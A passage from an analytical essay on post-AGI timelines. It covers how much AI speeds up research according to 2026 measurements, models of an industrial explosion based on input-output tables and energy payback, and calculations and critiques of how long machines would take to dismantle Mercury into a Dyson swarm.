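The launcher is the last obstacle. It could be a beam, such as a bank of lasers that pushes a light craft from a distance, or an engine that the craft carries. Either may behave differently at full power than in a small model, so a full-scale test can't begin until builders have finished the machine. MacAskill made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which took a long time to build however quickly physicists could think. His most extreme example was an ideal trial of how diet early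 in life affects life expectancy, which would take 70 years because it has to follow people until they die.

### How far experiments could speed up

The length of an experimental programme is the number of rounds of experiments multiplied by the time each round takes. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies describe ways to reduce the number of rounds.

Researchers can shorten a programme without making any single test faster. When they don't know which of many options will work, they can test them in parallel, for example by putting a thousand alloys in furnaces at once. They can also choose their experiments better. With so much AI reasoning available, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results in detail. If this cut a ten-year programme from 20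 six-month rounds of tests to four, the programme would take two years (own calculation).

Simulation can eliminate some rounds of physical testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse list materials science and robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments, and say AI could also extract more from existing data. But a simulation covers only the causes of failure its makers thought to include, and one purpose of a first full-scale test is to find the others.

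Given these replies, a speed-up of five or ten times is plausible for work that consists of many short rounds, such as finding a better alloy or improving a robot's grip. The replies do little to show that AI could shorten work that requires a single long test. Designers might avoid the need for such a test by sending thousands of cheap probes made of different materials and accepting that many will fail. This would save years of waiting but require a much larger launch programme.

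MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces any technology. They say this would delay, but not prevent, a century of technological progress in a decade. But a delay of a few years matters a great deal to an estimate of the time from AGI to a launch.

### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The best measurements of the speed-up come from AI research, where most experiments are computer runs. Mathematics needs no experiments, and the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that the AI model Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.

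In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

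METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

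The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Applied to the extra 0.9, that share means AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still short of a doubling (own calculation).

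Even the overall doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A year of faster progress at one company also doesn't establish a sustained doubling. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's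 research but said that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Still, the finding was higher than many people had expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

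Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures in informal polls, where those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In METR's 2025 trial, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

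Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. By the formula above, this would happen if a little under half of the research process still ran at its old speed (own calculation). The slow part would probably include training runs and experiments that wait for chips. If AI research, with its quick digital experiments, has that much slow work, assuming that only 20% of a starship programme is slow looks optimistic.

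OpenAI's figures also show an uneven speed-up. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

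AI progress could accelerate much further if each improvement helped produce the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual increase since coding agents appeared at about 9% per point, so the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though the effect had been strengthening. They published in September, before METR's findings about Anthropic, and warn that both their data and their model are very uncertain.

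Cunningham and colleagues also explain how such an acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose computing needs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, then slows as the other process comes to use nearly all of the computing. Experiments limit a probe programme in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could also advance faster in work that is easy to check, such as code and parts of mathematics, than elsewhere. Researchers can test a new algorithm in hours, but they can't test a starship's shield that quickly, and the 2026 measurements give almost no indication of how much AI would speed up that kind of test.

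## Estimating how fast industry and energy could grow

How soon a probe could launch after AGI depends partly on how fast industry can grow. Even with a finished design, making and launching the probe would require building the necessary mines, factories and power plants. Forecasters who expect very fast growth describe an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines and production compounds without needing more human workers.

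They usually give the speed as a doubling time, the time in which a quantity such as energy output or the number of robots doubles. A doubling time converts into years like this:

years = log₂(target ÷ starting level) × doubling time

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and about nine months at one every four weeks. When forecasters give a continuous growth rate instead, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate, so an economy growing at 0.59 a year doubles every 1.2 years. These calculations assume a constant doubling time. Most estimates of an industrial explosion have slow early doublings and faster later ones, so the total time is the sum of the individual doubling times.

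### From directed workers to robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published for feedback, divides rapid industrial growth into three stages. Forethought expects this growth to start later and move more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI, because physical work is more varied than cognitive work, there is less data on it, and building a factory takes longer than training an AI model.

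At first, AI directs human workers. It could follow each person's work through a phone's camera and microphone and give advice in real time, while also reorganising factories and coordinating crews. To estimate the effect, Forethought multiplies three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Firms become about three times as productive, matching today's top firms. The number of manual workers doubles as people leave desk jobs that AI has taken over. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten. According to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this gain would arrive within a few years.

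Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Extra workers also need machines and materials. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a much smaller figure for the gain from better management. He reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average factory from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap.

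Workers directed by AI can only work so fast, so growth eventually depends on robots. Forethought estimates the robots' first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run the machines. The first compares the value factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Forethought thinks much better management could cut that time by a factor of two to four.

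The other method estimates how quickly a robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, which cost much more when builders have to finish them in weeks. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Excluding the wages of human designers and managers from the robot's price lowers the estimate to about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

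Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. In most industries with good data, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times, and Forethought expects the robot growth rate to double after the robot stock doubles one to five times. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things precisely. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, and Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days.

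### What it takes to copy an economy

Binder's series starts from government records of what each industry buys. For every dollar of cars, say, the US input-output tables give the dollars of steel, electronics and electricity that went into them. Binder adds how much equipment each of 398 sectors needs and how fast it wears out. If machines do all the work and every sector reinvests everything it makes, then

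x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x is the list of every sector's output. For each dollar of yearly output, A gives the materials and parts used up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow. Suppose an economy had only one sector, which needed a dollar of equipment for each dollar of yearly output and used up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment to produce it. It would have 50 cents left to spend on new equipment, so it would grow at 0.5 a year and double in 1.4 years (own calculation).

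Binder then adds the complications one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The table gives the doubling time in years, converted from his growth rates.

| Assumption | Today's working hours | Plants staffed round the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips replace workers, at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
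| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New plants take time to start producing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots hardly slows growth. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour, and works almost all the time, pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years at today's working hours. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, since there is little point in building more factories without more people to staff them.

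*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output analysis, which has a respectable record. Binder notes that Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting a familiar economy five years ahead. Binder applies the method to an economy unlike any yet seen, in which machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% now.

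### Why the first doubling is slow

The fastest-growing economy would also devote about 20% of its output to construction and 7% to basic metals, up from 5% and 0.6%. Changing the mix of industries takes time because today's factories can't make enough machinery to expand every sector at once.

Binder first considers a simple case where investors put part of the existing economy's output into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests all its own output. The US invests about 13% of its GDP in physical capital. If all of that went to the automated industry, total output would double in about five years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. Compounding makes up for most of the difference in investment, so this growth could start without a whole country taking part.

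Binder's fuller model follows 71 sectors and doesn't let people's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses utilities as his measure of the whole economy. If plants run round the clock and new ones start producing as soon as someone pays for them, utilities double in 2.4 years, reach four times today's output after 3.8 years and eight times after 4.9. With a half-year delay before new plants produce, and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

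Binder's calculation assumes that engineers have already developed robots able to replace human workers. If that development takes three years after AGI, the first doubling of energy output comes about seven years after AGI. Binder also notes that industry will probably have shifted some way towards automation by the time AGI arrives, which would make the transition shorter than calculated.

### How far the doubling time could fall

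All these figures assume today's production methods, which engineers chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. With cheap robot labour, some old methods become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might beat a 2017 mill with five if it needs less equipment per tonne of steel. Factories could also do without offices and staff services. Cheap machines that wear out quickly would replace durable ones, because an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. Binder estimates that changes like these, with no new technology, would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

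To estimate how much new technology could speed up this growth, he uses energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Even if all its output is reinvested, an energy supply can't grow faster than one divided by its payback time, so its doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time. Solar panels in large solar farms today have a payback time of about a year, so the energy from them can't double in less than about eight months.

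Binder's minimal solar design shortens the energy payback time by using very little material. The panel is a plastic film about as thin as the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two layers of light-absorbing perovskite inside, and machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night. Everything is built to last only a year because the energy supply will have doubled many times by then. With power lines 1,000 km long, the system would repay the energy in its materials in about ten days. Binder estimates that the system could double about every 16 days, after counting the energy in the factories and the time it takes to build them. Doubling times for his other versions range from nine to 23 days.

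This is a limit on how fast energy could grow, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. Binder thinks the long supply chains for vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back. Parts of the design are also unproven. One battery catalyst needs to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

Delays become much more important at these speeds. In a simple one-sector economy, the growth rate g satisfies

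g = a·e^(−g·L)

where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the time between paying for new equipment and getting output from it. Doubling every four weeks with a half-year delay would require factories that earn back their own cost in about eleven hours. With a delay of three weeks, they would have 24 days (own calculation). So an economy that doubles every four weeks needs factories that go up in a few weeks as well as better solar panels. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which Binder uses as an example of current best practice, took 168 days.

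### Adding up 44 doublings

Going from today's 20 terawatts (TW) to the Sun's full output requires 44 doublings, which would take 3.4 years at a constant rate of one every four weeks. The table adds the slow start, using Binder's rounded figures of four years for the first doubling of energy and two for the second (own calculation).

| Schedule | Years to a thousandfold rise | Years to the Sun's full output |
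|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year throughout | 10 | 44 |
| Slow start, then one a year | 14 | 48 |
| Slow start, then one every six months | 10 | 27 |
| Slow start, then one a year, with the doubling time halving after every three doublings until it reaches four weeks | 11 | 14 |
| Slow start, then one every four weeks | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| One every four weeks throughout | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The slow start adds only four years to the schedule with yearly doublings, but it nearly triples the time with four-week doublings. The 3.4-year figure assumes that today's economy can switch to four-week doublings on the first day.

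The schedule with a shrinking doubling time follows Forethought's account most closely. The total would be about 11 years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and about 17 if it halved after every five. In the table's version, which totals 14 years, the first eight doublings take about 10.5 years and the remaining 36 take about 3.5.

### Where growth on Earth runs out

Those first eight doublings are roughly all that solar power on land allows. If panels covered all of Earth's land, Binder's film would deliver about 6,000 TW, 300 times what humanity uses now, or a little over eight doublings. The practical limit is lower, because nobody would cover every forest, field and city.

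Waste heat limits how much nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, could be used on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A solar panel on the ground mostly redirects sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but these other sources add new heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. Adding 20,000 TW, a thousand times today's energy use, would warm it by roughly 10°C before climate feedbacks (own calculation). A thousandfold rise therefore means either moving much of industry into space or accepting ruinous warming.

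So about 36 of the 44 doublings would have to happen off the Earth, probably with material from taking Mercury apart. Binder's input-output tables describe mills and mines that use air, water and rich ores, so they are evidence only for about the first eight doublings. Factories on an airless planet could copy themselves faster or slower than the tables suggest.

### Ores, fuels and chips

Binder checks whether raw materials would stop growth sooner. As miners exhaust the best deposits, each tonne of metal takes more equipment to extract. He estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times as much. This has little effect on growth because mining is only about 1% of output. In his worst case, all mining, oil and gas need twenty times the equipment, and the doubling time stretches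 to about four years, mostly because of oil and gas.

Oil is a tighter limit. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, so the switch to other energy has to begin within about two doublings. If solar panels and batteries supply all the energy, at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to about 1.5, before counting construction delays. That estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* said was far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. The headline figure of one doubling a year therefore depends on burning fossil fuels. With today's technology, a solar-powered economy would probably take closer to two years to double.

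Some scarce elements would also run short. Binder's solar film would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 TW, only a few doublings away. Seawater contains more iodine, and designs without caesium should be possible. The reader who raised the battery problem also calculated that extracting gold and silver from ordinary rock at today's production rates would cost more than the economy's entire output, though manufacturers would use less as prices rose.

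Chips are the more serious worry. One reader thought doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology would be difficult, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity makes up for long waits. Both can be right, because an industry's share of spending doesn't show how long it takes to expand. A tiny sector can hold up everything else if only a few firms can make a certain machine and training more suppliers takes years. Binder acknowledged that there could be such a bottleneck hidden within one of his larger sectors.

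### Permits and willing buyers

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, says the annual doubling would hold "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That is about right for moderate delays. If new buildings took two years to become useful, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 years to 1.4.

Power plants can take much longer. A plant that takes ten years to approve and build ties up the average dollar for about five years. If all new equipment took that long, the simple one-sector formula gives a doubling time of 2.9 years (own calculation). Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes no waiting for regulators and construction as fast as anyone has achieved, so it doesn't apply to a country that keeps its current permit rules.

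Binder replies that the growth would happen wherever governments allow it. A state that bans the robots would lose the industry to its neighbour, and a country that holds back would end up with a much smaller industrial base than its rivals. If two countries start equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has twice the output after about two years. This is a reasonable argument that some country would go ahead, but a weaker one that the growth would be fast, because that country would still need machine tools and chips that other countries make.

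Growth could also stop because people have enough. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. He expects people to want new things as well, such as custom-built mansions, but consumers are unlikely to want a thousand times more. Growth beyond consumer demand would need buyers with larger aims, such as governments in an arms race or someone who wants to build a swarm.

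### Flies, rats and small machines

Claims that industry could double in days rest mainly on biology, usually on the example of fruit flies. Some bacteria double within hours, but Forethought prefers flies because they have brains and so might be able to carry out complicated instructions. Since flies may still be too simple to rebuild an economy, it adds rats, which double in about six weeks, as a cautious comparison.

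This is good evidence that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but poor evidence about factories. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling time leaves out the work of turning raw materials into usable parts, which is most of what an industrial economy does. Algae are a closer comparison because they grow on sunlight and simple nutrients, and the fastest kinds double every couple of hours. But as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. A machine that could do those jobs would also need wires, furnaces and chips, which no organism makes.

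A more relevant argument starts from machine tools. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had calculated that a workshop that makes its own equipment could double in about a year. He argued that most industrial processes, except in ovens and electric motors, run five times faster if everything is five times smaller. With round-the-clock work and shorter-lived equipment as well, he estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small workshops could multiply first and make full-sized goods later. The calculation is rough, but it concerns metalworking machines, and engineers could test it by building one.

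### Possible is not the same as likely

In an online debate about AGI and energy, one sceptic put the probability of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. He argued that energy use has grown only about tenfold in the past century, and that its fastest doubling took about 18 years. A medium or large power plant takes five to ten years to build even without legal obstacles. At a thousand times today's energy use, known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about three months.

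The fuel argument does little to weaken a plan based on sunlight. The historical record is a better argument, but it comes from economies that couldn't manufacture workers. Others agreed that anything like today's industrial society wouldn't get there in 20 years, and replied that vast numbers of superintelligences might design a much faster-growing one. Both sides could accept Binder's tables, but they disagree about whether and how soon machines will take over all the work.

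Binder's results assume full automation. He says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes that they may be right. He also considers partial automation, where if humans still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to those tasks and output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, which is enough to transform the world economy but far too few to build a swarm.

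In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of the interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the input-output tables can't show whether full automation will arrive, whether governments will allow the growth, or whether anyone will want it.

A thousandfold rise within 20 years of AGI would need full automation early enough, governments that permit rapid building, and a move of heavy industry into space. If each of these has a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 12.5% (own calculation). The sceptic's figure is defensible only for someone who thinks all three are unlikely or one is close to impossible.

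## How long a Dyson swarm would take to build

Once industry outgrows the Earth, it needs rock and sunlight from somewhere else, and Mercury has plenty of both. The best-known estimate of how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates that they could take the planet apart in 31 years and 85 days. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could collect enough energy to send probes to every galaxy within reach, which they estimated would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

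Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation, and their clock starts when mining begins.

### The loop

Machines on Mercury dig up rock, and electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers throw it into space. Factories there turn it into collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury. With more power, the machines can dig and launch faster. Calculating the build time requires seven inputs.

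| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Mercury's mass | 3.3 × 10²³ kg, half of it usable for collectors |
| Weight of the collectors | 3.92 kg per square metre, the same as iron half a millimetre thick |
| Efficiency | a third of the sunlight that collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power |
| Power spent on launching | a tenth, with the rest going to processing and losses |
| Energy to launch a kilogram | about 9 megajoules |
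| Cycle time | five years to turn rock into working collectors |
| Starting power | one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |

Armstrong and Sandberg got the weight of 3.92 kg per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit, so it is not an engineering requirement. Most of each collector would be a mirror that concentrates light on a heat engine or solar cells. The mirror would be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame.

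Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so the starting array supplies 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power launches 33 kg of rock a second. Half the rock becomes collectors, enough for about 135 square kilometres a year (own calculation). In the first five years the array launches material for about 670 times its own area, but power stays flat because none of the new collectors are working yet. *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a power curve that then jumps when the first generation of collectors comes online, jumps again with the second, and gradually smooths out.

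Armstrong and Sandberg print no growth equation, but their assumptions imply one:

A′(t) = k × A(t − T)

Here A is the area of working collectors, A′ is the rate at which new area starts working, k is 135 per year, and T is the cycle time. After a few cycles the area grows at a steady rate g, which satisfies g = k·e^(−gT), the same formula that gave the effect of construction delays on an economy. With a five-year cycle, g is 0.98 a year, so the swarm doubles every eight and a half months.

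By this equation, launching all of Mercury takes about 36 years, five more than in the original. Part of the difference may be that launches need less energy as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens. Using the average launch energy for the whole planet (5.5 megajoules per kilogram) reduces the time to 33 years. The last collectors start working five years after the last launch, so the 36-year estimate gives a complete swarm after about 41 years (all own calculations).

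Armstrong and Sandberg found that most of the mass leaves in the last four years, and the rebuilt equation gives a share of 98%. Ten years before the end, the machines have removed only about 0.005% of the planet. At the end, they launch ten trillion tonnes a second, which lowers the ground under them by some 90 metres an hour (own calculation). The energy budget allows this, but no one has designed mining equipment that could do it.

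An older paper, *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which searched for swarms around other stars, estimates that building one would probably take much longer than a thousand years. It describes a bootstrap problem, in which builders need a swarm's worth of energy before they have a swarm. Its example is Jupiter, whose gravitational energy equals about 800 years of the Sun's total output. Mercury's equals about 79 minutes (own calculation), so choosing a small planet removes most of the problem. The paper also compares a swarm to cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took centuries, but this argument is weaker still because masons, unlike self-replicating machines, could not build more workers.

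### Changing the inputs

Most of the inputs affect the build time less than one might expect. An array on the ground on Mercury would be in the dark half the time, with nights lasting 88 Earth days, but halving the starting power delays the finish by only eight and a half months. If only 1% of the power went into launching, the build would take 59 years instead of 36. The cycle time has a much larger effect, as the next table shows (all own calculations).

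| Cycle time | Doubling time once growth is steady | Years until the last launch | Years until the swarm is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 | 73 |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 | 41 |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 | 19 |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 | 11 |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has used this point in online discussions to argue that a swarm could come much sooner. Working from memory, he took the five years to be a doubling time. He suggested that machines that doubled every six months might finish in three years instead of 30, and those that doubled every month might finish in six months. To show that a month is plausible, he noted that grass doubles in about that time and that car factories make roughly their own weight in cars every year.

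He is right that faster machines would save decades, but his figures are too low. Each cycle lasts five years, and the swarm grows more than a hundredfold in that time. Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, which is 28 years if the swarm doubles every six months and 4.6 years if it doubles every month (own calculation). In another exchange he started from a colony weighing a billion kilograms and correctly got about four years with monthly doublings, but he said he was ignoring heat.

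Robots could also skip much of the slow beginning. thequantummilkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that panels on the ground don't need to be launched. If robots covered the planet with panels before launching anything, the launches would start with about 19 million times the original power and take 17 fewer years (own calculation). This saves time overall only if they can cover the planet in less than 17 years.

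Armstrong thinks the details hardly matter as long as the loop closes, meaning that the machines can make everything needed to build more of themselves. He thinks even an inefficient closed loop would take Mercury apart in a reasonable time, but that no process could without one. He called the original schedule "completely unrealistic" because he thinks the work would take 15 years or less. But closing the loop is harder than the equation suggests, because the equation tracks only energy and collectors and assumes that the mines, mass drivers and factories keep pace. Sandberg has since said that his main difficulty is working out how many of each machine to build at each stage.

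### Can the power reach Mercury?

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses can't make a spot brighter than the surface of the light source, because heat would flow from a colder body to a hotter one without any work. At most, they could make Mercury's whole sky as bright as the Sun.

That limit is real, and it comes to about 5 × 10²¹ watts. In the rebuilt equation, the swarm sends Mercury about 10²⁴ watts at the end, some 200 times more (own calculation). The critic's figure of 10¹⁵ watts must be too low, because more sunlight than that already falls on the planet.

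Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and beam the power to antennas on Mercury, instead of pointing mirrors at the planet. Each conversion loses some energy, but far too little to change the result. The critic answered that the second law covers every method of concentrating heat, including this one. But the collectors produce electricity, which isn't heat, and they satisfy the second law by releasing waste heat into cold space. Solar panels can power an electric arc hotter than the surface of the Sun without violating that law.

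### Would the planet melt?

The heat objection is much stronger. Power that reaches Mercury and doesn't leave with the launched rock turns into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it away. If nine-tenths of the final 10²⁴ watts became heat on the ground, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin (K), nearly four times the temperature of the Sun's surface (own calculation). Iron and most rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K.

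thequantummilkman turned this into an estimate of time. A surface can radiate only so much at a given temperature, so whatever temperature the machines can stand sets a maximum rate of launching. The process would reach that limit about two decades in and then take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. This assumes that launching produces as much heat as it does useful work, which is more generous than the original. On that basis, launching all of Mercury would take about 53 years at 4,000 K, roughly the highest melting point of any known material, and about 13,600 years at 1,000 K (own calculation). If only a tenth of the power did useful work and the rest heated the ground, these times would be nine times longer.

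Builders could try to get around the limit in several ways, which thequantummilkman reviews. Storing the heat inside Mercury would not work because heat spreads through rock very slowly, and even if it spread evenly, the Sun's full output would melt the whole planet within hours. Covering the surface in tungsten might keep the iron from boiling off, but the equipment receiving the power would probably be the hottest part. A better idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres high and have a heavy satellite scoop it up, which would put most of the heat in the satellite. Nobody has worked out how large the scoops would have to be to survive the collisions.

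Processing the rock in orbit would also help, and Armstrong and Sandberg already place their factories there. If all processing moved off the planet, only the launchers would heat it. But to launch at the final rate without heating the surface above 1,000 K, they could waste only about one part in 20,000 of their power (own calculation).

So the 31-year result doesn't hold for a complete swarm of heavy collectors made from Mercury. Faster machines, such as ones with a one-month cycle, would reach the limit sooner but wouldn't raise it, because it depends on Mercury's area and surface temperature.

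### Lighter collectors and smaller bodies

Building the swarm from much less rock would produce much less heat. Sandberg says he now prefers collectors that use the Sun's heat to drive an engine because, unlike solar cells, they can use the whole spectrum. He also prefers very thin foil to heavy collectors. The foils would be statites, sheets so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity, so they hover instead of orbiting. This would cut the material needed by orders of magnitude. He wrote that the biggest asteroids would be enough, so Mercury could be left alone.

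A perfectly reflecting sheet hovers if it weighs about 1.5 grams per square metre, about 2,600 times less than the collectors in the 2013 paper. A complete swarm of these sheets at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, around a quarter of the mass of the large asteroid Vesta. If the material still came from Mercury, launching it at 1,000 K would take about nine years instead of 13,600. With the original five-year cycle and no heat limit, the complete swarm would take about 17 years instead of 41 (all own calculations).

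However, the 1.5 grams per square metre has to include the whole collector, with its engine and whatever beams the power away. Kitchen foil weighs nearly thirty times as much for the same area. thequantummilkman asks whether even a sheet of iron a few thousandths of a millimetre thick would stay rigid. Nobody has built a power-producing collector near this weight.

Asteroids ease the heat problem in another way. The energy needed to take a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, while its radiating surface grows only with the square, so many small bodies cool far more easily than one large one. But the main belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so it could supply at most 0.7% of a swarm built with the 2013 collectors, though a complete foil swarm would use only about 5% of the belt (own calculation). Sunlight in the belt is also some fifty times weaker than at Mercury, which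 would slow the early cycles of any solar-powered factory.

### 0.001%, 1% and 100% of the Sun

A swarm that catches only 0.001% of the Sun's light would collect 190 million times as much power as humanity uses. One that catches 1% would meet the prediction markets' threshold. The table compares the three sizes, assuming the 2013 paper's heavy collectors and five-year cycle. The last two columns give only the time spent launching at the heat limit, with the same generous assumption about waste heat as before (all own calculations).

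| Share of the Sun's light | Rock needed | Years from the start of mining, no heat limit | Launching time at 1,000 K | Launching time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ kg | 29 | 12 weeks | 5 days |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10²¹ kg | 36 | 220 years | 14 years |
| 100% | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 41 | 13,600 years | 850 years |

Without a heat limit, the smallest swarm comes seven years before the 1% swarm and twelve years before the complete one. The twelve-year gap is modest because it covers only the last 17 doublings, and by then each doubling takes less than nine months.

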